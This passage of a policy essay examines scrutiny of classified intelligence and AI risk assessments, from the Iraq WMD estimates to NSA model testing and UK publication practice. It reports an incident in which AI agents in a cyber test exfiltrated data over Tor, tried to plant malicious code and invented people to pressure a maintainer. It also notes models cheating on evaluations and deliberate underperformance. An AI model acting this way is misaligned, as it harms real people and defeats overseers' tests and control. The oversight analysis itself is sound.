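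The true number is probably impossible to establish, because senators were recalling events from several years before and, given the war, by then had a good reason to say they had been careful. But even 22 is less than a quarter of the Senate.

Many senators had relied on briefings. John Kerry said he read only the summary because senior officials had given him the information "straight". This saved time, but it left him dependent on an administration that was asking for his vote.

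Reading the estimate could affect a senator's vote. PolitiFact's *When a briefing isn't as good as a book* reports that Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, voted against the Iraq war and cited the document's dissents, which came mainly from the State and Energy departments. Patrick Leahy said reading it was enough to make him vote no. But Pat Roberts read the same estimate and concluded that Iraq had the weapons. Careful readers could see that the experts disagreed, but they couldn't tell who was right.

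Members who did not go into the vault could read the CIA's public white paper, which came out a week before the vote (Carnegie Endowment, 2004). The white paper left out many of the doubts that had impressed Graham.

Best reports a proposal for more committee hearings on estimates, where members could test the evidence and find out how much support each conclusion had. The objections are that more people would learn about secret sources, and that politicians might pick whichever view suited them. The committees have shown they can do this work. The Senate committee's 2004 report on the Iraq estimate was thorough and highly critical, but it came out more than a year after the invasion.

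### Cleared outside scientists

A scientist with a security clearance and a job elsewhere can bring knowledge that an agency lacks and has less to lose by criticising it. The British Cabinet Office used to have part-time scientific advisers, such as Lord Cherwell and Lord Zuckerman, who were close enough to the work to challenge it. The Butler review suggested appointing another and occasionally sending technical assessments for outside review. In 2005 the UK government saw no need for a separate adviser because it already had a chief scientific adviser, though it did add an officer with scientific experience to the team assessing weapons.

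JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists, has advised the US government on technical questions, many of them classified, since 1960. James Clapper told senators in 2010 that the intelligence agencies had also begun asking outside readers to look at estimates.

The agency usually chooses these scientists, decides what they will see and controls whether anyone else reads their advice. A panel can correctly answer the question it is given without learning that a more important one exists. Even so, this check comes closest to supplying what was missing in Jones's case, because people with technical knowledge examine the secret evidence while there is time to change the conclusion.

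### Later inquiries

An inquiry held after the event can compare an assessment with what happened, which no earlier check can do. Butler's committee obtained lists of the intelligence behind the JIC's assessments, including reports that the agencies had rejected. It compared the intelligence with the assessments, and then with what searchers had found in Iraq. It heard 47 witnesses and finished in a little over five months, but the war had begun almost a year before the committee first met.

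The Iraq Inquiry recommended making this kind of review more routine. *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002* proposes that after a government publicly uses assessed intelligence to support a policy decision, an independent body should examine both the assessment and the intelligence behind it, and suggests the Intelligence and Security Committee for the role.

This rule is sensible because ministers who expect a review have a reason to be careful with the evidence. But it covers only assessments that a government uses in public. Ministers could avoid a review by acting on an assessment without mentioning it, and those assessments already get the least scrutiny. A better rule would also require reviews of a sample of important secret assessments.

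### Checking the NSA's tests of AI models

Most of these checks are weaker for classified AI testing. In 2002 Jones already had a clearance and worked for the government, so the British agencies could have shown him the report. Many of the people who best understand frontier models work at companies and universities and have no clearance. The government can give them one, but it first has to decide it wants their help.

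The developer may be the only outsider who learns how its model did. It knows the model well and might notice, for example, that the testers had set it up badly. But while the developer has every reason to complain if the NSA wrongly decides that the model is a covered frontier model, it has little reason to object if the NSA wrongly clears the model, because it can then release the model without the extra review. Competitors might be glad to point out that a model was wrongly cleared, but they don't see the results.

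The NSA also sets the secret threshold and, on the usual reading of Executive Order 14409, applies it. If the threshold is too high, dangerous models will fall below it and the test records will look normal. To find the error, someone has to question the threshold itself, and the people who chose it have the easiest access to it. The order doesn't require anyone else to repeat the tests.

Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* raises the same concern, asking who evaluates the most powerful systems and who finds out the results. The Congressional Research Service notes that NIST's earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI didn't provide for public transparency either, and that they left out other frontier companies.

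Reviews after the event could work better for AI than they did for Iraq. Once a company releases a model, outside researchers can test it and publish what they find. Without waiting for a disaster, an independent body with clearances could compare those findings with the NSA's secret results every few months and look for dangers that the NSA had missed.

### Research centres as independent assessors

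In October 2026 the engineer Mingyan Liu proposed a way to separate the two jobs in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The Defense Department would choose federally funded research and development centres to act as third-party assessors. These are organisations that work for the government under long-term agreements, while universities or nonprofits usually run them. Liu names four candidates:

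- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
- the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing
- MIT Lincoln Laboratory
- Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute

The centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and experience in AI and cyber security. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the companies whose models they would assess. Government officials with clearances would still make the final decision. Liu compares this with FedRAMP, the programme that checks the security of cloud services before federal agencies use them. Under the proposal, NIST would also publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

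Liu acknowledges that an extra assessor would take time and money. The proposal calls this manageable because the centres already have defence contracts and the necessary facilities. They probably do have the facilities, but it's less certain that they have enough people who can get the best performance out of a new frontier model in the only 30 days the government has access to it.

A more serious objection is that the centres would be independent of the developers but not of the government. The Defense Department would choose the assessors, and the NSA, which is part of the department, sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses centre on Liu's list. A centre might hesitate to tell an important customer that its threshold is wrong.

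One answer is a centre that works for another department. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a similar research centre for the Commerce Department. That laboratory would be further from the NSA, but it would also provide expertise for export promotion, which could make it reluctant to report that an American product is dangerous.

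The last objection is that the agencies could ignore the assessor. Jones put his concerns in writing, and his managers overruled him without showing him the evidence they relied on. An assessor could be in the same position if the NSA controls what the assessor sees and is the only reader of the assessor's report.

The proposal still has value because it would show technical experts the secret evidence before officials decide, which the British agencies failed to do in 2002. It would work much better if the assessors could examine the threshold as well as the test results, and if their written reasons for any disagreement with the NSA went to the congressional intelligence committees. The committees' members may not read every page, but their staff would know there was a disagreement to investigate.

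## What can a government publish about AI risk without giving the secrets away?

A government can publish most of an AI risk assessment if it decides separately whether to release each part. The test questions may need to stay secret for years, but the definitions usually contain no secrets. When officials classify a whole document because some of it is sensitive, they also hide information that wouldn't help an attacker, such as how confident the assessors were and whether any of them disagreed.

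### The parts of an assessment

| Part | What publishing it could expose | What hiding it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Question and definitions | Usually little, though a very specific question can show what an agency is worried about | Readers think the finding covers more than it does |
| Threshold | The level of capability that officials consider dangerous | Nobody outside can argue that it is too high or too low |
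| Method | In general terms, little; in detail, perhaps how to carry out an attack | Other scientists can't find flaws in the testing |
| Test questions | The answers, which models may then memorise; some questions are dangerous in themselves | Readers can't tell whether the questions are relevant or too easy |
| Results | Which model would be most useful to an attacker, or a flaw nobody has repaired | Buyers and operators can't compare models |
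| Confidence | Almost nothing, unless a sudden rise hints at a new source | A guess looks like a fact |
| Dissents | Which agency has special knowledge | Readers don't learn that the specialists disagreed |
| Threat intelligence | Human sources and ways of collecting information | Outsiders can't tell whether any real attacker is interested |
| Advice | A hint about where the weakness is | People who could protect themselves do nothing |

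A government can most easily publish its definitions and how confident it is in its judgments, and doing so prevents some of the worst misunderstandings. Readers of the 2007 judgments on Iran misunderstood the word "program", and readers of the 2002 dossier on Iraq didn't know how thin the evidence was.

Whether to publish the threshold, which Executive Order 14409 keeps classified, is a harder question. One argument for secrecy is that a developer that knew the threshold could aim for a score just below it. But a developer that did so by really weakening its model's hacking skills would have reduced the danger. A dishonest developer could make its model underperform on the test without knowing exactly where the threshold was.

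A better argument is that a foreign intelligence service might infer from the number how strong an attack American agencies think they can handle. A description in words would reveal much less. On UK AISI's scale, for example, an "apprentice" cyber task needs one to three years of experience and an "expert" task at least ten. A government could announce that it reviews any model able to do expert tasks reliably, and keep the exact pass mark secret.

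Officials can also separate threat intelligence from the advice based on it. National Intelligence University (2024), which teaches US intelligence officers, argues that declassified threat assessments help businesses manage their risks and increase public trust in the government. It cites the rapid release of intelligence to critical infrastructure operators as an example.

### Britain's National Risk Register

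The UK government already publishes a version of its classified National Security Risk Assessment. This public version, the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July and covers risks from floods to terrorism. The 2023 edition was the first to follow the classified assessment directly, according to its *Foreword*.

Officials use the classified version for their own planning, while the public register is for businesses, charities and others who prepare for emergencies. The Cabinet Office left some material out of the 2023 register for national security or commercial reasons. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes the current edition as "transparent by default", but adds that some highly sensitive areas "are not published or individually listed". In *UK risk register digest*, the resilience writer Robert Hall reasonably expects the classified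 version to also contain a profile of the country's vulnerabilities.

It makes sense to leave that out. A water company can prepare for a cyber attack without the government telling everyone which treatment works is easiest to attack. But the guide's list of the most significant risks includes only those the government was willing to publish, and readers don't know how many are missing or how serious they are.

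For each risk, officials imagine a reasonable worst case, which is the worst plausible version excluding highly unlikely extremes. They score its impact from 1 to 5 based on seven kinds of harm, including harm to people, the economy and essential services. They then place its likelihood in one of five bands: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. They estimate the likelihood of attacks over the next two years, because malicious threats change quickly, and of accidents and natural disasters over the next five. Panels that include outside experts review the results.

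Wide probability bands protect secrets. Suppose a new source leads officials to raise their estimate of the chance of an attack from 6% to 20%. Both figures fall in the same band, so the published score doesn't change and the attacker can't tell that anyone has noticed. But the public also can't tell that the estimate has more than tripled. Wide bands work well for long-term planning but poorly for warning people about sudden changes.

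### AI in the 2026 register

The guide includes 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, but AI doesn't have its own place on the chart of likelihood and impact. The government treats AI as a chronic risk, one that does its damage gradually, like climate change. The UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* covers 26 such risks and uses a different method. AI enters the main register through other risks, because the officials responsible for each one have to show how AI and the other chronic risks affect it. The guide mentions that AI can automate cyber attacks, speed them up and make them possible for less skilled people.

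Defence Online (2026) reports that the government added seven risks this year. The guide describes them:

- a cyber attack on water infrastructure
- a cyber attack on data infrastructure
- other disruption to data infrastructure
- a failure of digital systems like the global IT outage of July 2024
- interference in democracy
- serious disruption to the criminal justice system
- accidental damage to the gas network

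AI could make several of these worse, but none involves an AI system acting against its operators' wishes. Dan Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered a February parliamentary question about whether the next register would include such loss-of-control scenarios. He replied for the Cabinet Office that officials keep all the risks under review and that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a chronic risk.

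The chronic category suits AI's effect on jobs much better than it suits a model that breaks into a company's servers over a weekend. The government could describe such a break-in as an acute risk without using secret test results. But it would have very little data for choosing a likelihood band, and a number on an official chart might look better founded than it was. It could publish the scenario with its impact score and say that the evidence doesn't yet support a likelihood estimate.

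### What UK AISI publishes

The register covers how likely and how harmful a danger is, but gives little detail on AI. UK AISI publishes much more about AI, but nearly all of it is about what AI systems can do.

For its first two years, the AI Security Institute shared results mainly inside government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It published the *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025 because it thought the public needed evidence about AI's rapid progress. The report draws on tests of more than 30 models. In early 2024 models could complete just over 10% of apprentice-level cyber tasks, and by late 2025 they could complete half. Their success in tests of the skills needed for self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers, rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The testers also found ways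 around the safeguards of every system they examined.

These findings are alarming, but they wouldn't help anyone carry out an attack. UK AISI left out details of its high-risk tasks "to prevent misuse". It also combined results from many models without naming the models or companies, saying it wanted to show trends rather than compare developers.

Leaving out models' names keeps useful information from people choosing between them. UK AISI's report describes two models, released six months apart, with safeguards against biological misuse. An expert needed about 40 times as much effort to get past the newer model's safeguards as the older one's. A university choosing a chatbot for its biology department would like to know which model was which, but so would someone looking for the weaker one. UK AISI could reasonably withhold the names until the developer of the weaker model had improved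 or withdrawn it, but after that, withholding them mainly protects the developer.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) sometimes names the models it tests. *Updates on AISI's work* lists evaluations of the cyber skills of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated multi-step attacks. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. CAISI rarely publishes such unflattering findings about leading American models.

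It has also published a comparison of open and closed models, which is missing from the American public record. In July it found that two leading open models from China, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. A bank's security team can use the gap to guess when criminals will have free access to skills that only paying customers have today.

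The same list includes some awkward findings about the tests, which readers need to know to interpret UK AISI's scores. UK AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and showed that models do better when testers let them use more computing power.

### The incident in UK AISI's own tests

On 28 July 2026, two weeks after the register appeared, UK AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. They discovered that AI agents working on a cyber challenge had been acting against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press one of the project's maintainers into accepting it. A maintainer refused the code, and investigators found no real-world harm.

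The following month, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published its own account, *Incident Report* (2026), which states that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI also admitted that it had given the agents open internet access, had no live monitoring designed for the test, and had sometimes set up the task so that the agent believed no legitimate solution existed.

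Because the report gives the number of runs for each model, readers can work out the rates. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (3%). But the runs weren't independent, so the true difference between the models could be much smaller than the gap between these rates. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used accounts and files it had left behind. If a government had published only "17 of the 19 actions", readers couldn't have worked out the rates or known that the runs were connected.

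The account doesn't name the software project or the people the agents targeted. The public lost little by this omission, because UK AISI had notified GitHub, which hosts the project, and contacted others who were affected. UK AISI said it couldn't yet tell how likely such behaviour was elsewhere, or whether the agent thought it was in a fictional test. It also published a 35-page technical report. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators had wondered whether that summer's AI incidents were publicity stunts for the developers' products. That is hard to believe in this case, because the account makes the testers' own security look poor.

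The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, published on 1 October 2026, explains the security changes the institute made before resuming most of its testing. AISI published these changes to help other testers, who could easily have made the same mistakes.

### System cards

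Findings from government tests can also reach the public through a system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model and its testing. For a classified American test, the card may be the only public sign that it happened. But the developer writes the card, and has a reason to quote reassuring results in full and unfavorable ones briefly.

A true statement in a card can still mislead. UK AISI says it sometimes tests a model before release, or with different safeguards from those in the public version, so "UK AISI tested this model" may be true of a version that no customer will use. A reader needs to know which version the testers had, whether its safeguards were on, how long they had it, and whether they approved the developer's summary. A government could solve most of this by writing its own short statement and letting the developer print all of it or none.

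The card also can't include results for models the government never tested. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, September 2026) described reports that UK AISI would not get access to the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. UK AISI can still test a model after release, as any customer can, but that is too late to influence the release. When testing is voluntary, a government that publishes critical results also risks losing access.

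### Twenty-six tasks out of forty

Suppose a government gives extra review to any model that can solve at least 60% of hacking tasks of a certain kind. Its testers have 40 secret tasks, and a new model solves 26 of them, or 65%. An official wants to announce that the model has crossed the threshold.

The 40 tasks are a sample of all the tasks the testers could have written. A standard way to find the range of true success rates that fit the result is the Wilson interval:

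(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the observed rate (0.65), *n* is the number of tasks (40), and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The answer runs from about 50% to 78%, so the model's true rate could easily be below 60%. A model that could solve exactly 60% of such tasks would get 26 or more right nearly a third of the time. Even one with a true rate of 55% would do so about 13% of the time.

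The result makes it more likely than not that the model is above the line. If every true rate had seemed equally likely before the test, the chance would now be about 73%. To rule out a true rate of 60% with the same score, the testers would need roughly 370 tasks. UK AISI normally runs each task ten times, which shows how consistently a model solves that task, but repeats don't make up for too few different tasks.

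The government should still review the model if its rule requires a review for any score of 24 or more, since the model meets that threshold. A cautious rule should catch some models that turn out to be harmless. But it would be a mistake to present the decision to review the model as a finding about the model.

A faithful public summary might say, "The model solved 26 of 40 hacking tasks (65%), slightly above our review level of 60%, but the test was too small to show whether its true success rate is above that level." An advocate for tougher controls might describe the same result as, "Government testing has confirmed that the model has crossed the national security threshold for cyber attacks."

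The advocate's sentence is misleading, although an official could defend nearly every word of it because the score was above the threshold. The word "confirmed" hides the uncertainty in the result, which readers can't estimate without knowing the number of tasks. The sentence also presents a score on one test as a fact about the model. The phrase "national security threshold" suggests a judgement about danger, although the testers measured only capability. The developer could just as easily mislead people in the other direction by announcing that testers "found no conclusive evidence" that its model exceeds the threshold.

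A government can report a test result accurately while keeping the numbers secret. It could write that a model scored slightly above its review level in a small classified test, and that the test can't show whether the model is really above or below that level. Including this caveat doesn't reveal anything about the tasks.

### Verdicts that reveal the threshold

One objection to publishing even simple verdicts is that outsiders could use them to work out a secret threshold. Suppose public cyber tests score models from 0 to 100, and the government announces that a model scoring 50 is below its threshold and one scoring 80 is above it. The threshold must then correspond to a score between 50 and 80. A verdict on a model scoring 65 would halve that range, and three more well-placed verdicts would shrink it to less than two points.

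Real models don't arrive at such convenient intervals, and a small test gives noisy verdicts, so the process would be slower and less exact. Under Executive Order 14409, a developer can also ask officials about a model still under development, so a company with several versions in training might be able to locate the threshold without any public announcement. Hiding the verdicts therefore protects the threshold better from foreign governments and the public than from the companies.

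If officials describe the threshold roughly in public, as UK AISI's levels of expertise would allow, there is much less for anyone to work out. They could also change the exact number from time to time. That would make old verdicts less useful to spies, but also to voters who want to know whether models are getting more dangerous. The government would need to announce each change, even if it didn't say how large it was.

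### Drafting both versions together

In September 2026 the British prime minister promised to work towards standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely and with "appropriate transparency", according to the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). Because "appropriate" can be interpreted in many ways, the government could begin by setting rules for its own publications.

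As a rule, the people who write a classified assessment should write the public version at the same time. They know which caveats matter and can word a judgement so that it makes sense without the secret evidence. Officials who wait until they urgently need to publish may face the dilemma Stephen Hadley faced in 2007, when releasing the text would have confused people and rewriting it would have looked dishonest.

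Mike McConnell's worry about candour applies here, because analysts who are thinking about press coverage may soften the classified version too. It could help if the agencies agreed on the classified judgements first and then wrote the public version, before sending either to a minister.

Attackers can also combine pieces of information that are harmless on their own. One report might mention that a model did well against a certain type of industrial controller, and a purchasing notice might show which water company uses that controller. The people who draft the report may miss the connection, so somebody else needs to compare the draft with what is already public. That takes longer every year as the public record grows. The risk of such combinations is a good reason to keep technical detail out of the public version, but it rarely justifies removing a conclusion or a statement of confidence.

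### A date fixed in advance

If the government sets the publication date long before anyone knows the results, ministers can't release good news early and bad news on a holiday. Neither British series currently sets its dates this way. Officials update the National Risk Register "at appropriate intervals". UK AISI said it aimed to publish regular editions of its trends report but gave no dates. Ten months later, its list of updates didn't include a second edition.

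When a government publishes its report on a fixed date, leaving a model out can reveal information. If every major model has an entry in the spring report except one, readers, including attackers, will conclude that the missing model is dangerous or has exposed something secret. To prevent this, officials would sometimes have to leave out harmless models too, which makes the report less useful. They could keep it more useful by publishing assessments of several models together and allowing a single postponement of fixed length when a flaw has no fix yet. Urgent warnings shouldn't wait for the scheduled date.

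If the publication date is known, thieves also know when to look. *Early access to OBR Economic and Fiscal Outlook* (2026), by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), found that someone had opened the country's official economic forecast for March 2025 early 16 times, always through the same service provider. It recommended publishing future forecasts on the government's main website. These forecasts can move financial markets, and an AI assessment could be just as valuable to a trader, since the price of Bitcoin fell sharply after the NSA's warning about encryption in December 2026. But markets will react whenever the news comes out, and an unscheduled release gives insiders more chances to trade on it. The sensible response is to improve security and publish while markets are closed.

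### Policy in a separate document

After the Iraq dossier, Lord Butler recommended that governments keep their case for a policy separate from the intelligence assessment. Britain's publication of the AI trends report shows how this can work. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) promises a "clear, authoritative picture" and calls UK AISI's work "visible proof" of Britain's commitment to responsible AI. UK AISI is more modest in the report itself, where it warns that success in controlled tests may not carry over to the real world and that it may be underestimating what models can do. Because the documents are separate, readers can see that the promotional claims come from the government and not the testers.

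This rule's weakness is that most people will read only the factsheet or a news story about it. Ministers also choose which subjects to assess, so even a neutral report can serve a political purpose. Separation solves neither problem, but it lets journalists and opposition politicians compare the two texts and complain about the differences.

Governments should publish practical advice with the assessment, so that a hospital reading about a new kind of cyber attack also learns which systems to update. Ministers should argue for or against policies, such as banning a foreign model, separately and under their own names.

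### Stating what is missing

The public version should tell readers what kind of material officials removed and why. UK AISI, for example, explains that it withheld its methods for high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. The register's guide is vaguer, but it warns readers that the list is incomplete. Without such a notice, people tend to assume that the hidden evidence is stronger than what was published, as many did in 2002.

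Sometimes a public notice that a finding has been removed would reveal too much. If officials wrote that they had removed a finding about a particular encryption method, hostile intelligence services would start to study that method. Officials can usually avoid this by being less specific, for example by saying that the report omits some cyber security findings and that they will reconsider the omission in six months. When even that would help an attacker, they should tell the relevant legislative committee instead and add the notice later. This exception is easy to abuse, so the committee should be able to see how often officials use it.

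### A cleared reviewer

Somebody who has read both the classified and public versions should certify that they agree. The reviewer could come from a legislature's staff or from one of the independent research centres that the Federation of American Scientists has proposed as assessors of AI testing. A reviewer who refuses to sign should be able to say so publicly without revealing the secret reasons.

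The public would still have to trust someone with a clearance, and that person might depend on the agency for future work. A named reviewer with a fixed term and a job elsewhere would reduce this problem but not remove it.

A more practical danger is that the reviewer will check one sentence at a time. Most statements in the Iraq dossier stayed within the limits of the intelligence, but the overall impression was still wrong. The reviewer could test the impression by giving the public version to a few intelligent people without clearances. They would write down how likely and how serious they think the danger is, and how sure they think the government is, and the reviewer would compare their answers with the classified assessment. In the example of the 40 tasks, people who read the advocate's sentence would probably write that the model was dangerous and that the government was sure of it,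 which would give the reviewer good grounds for refusing to sign.
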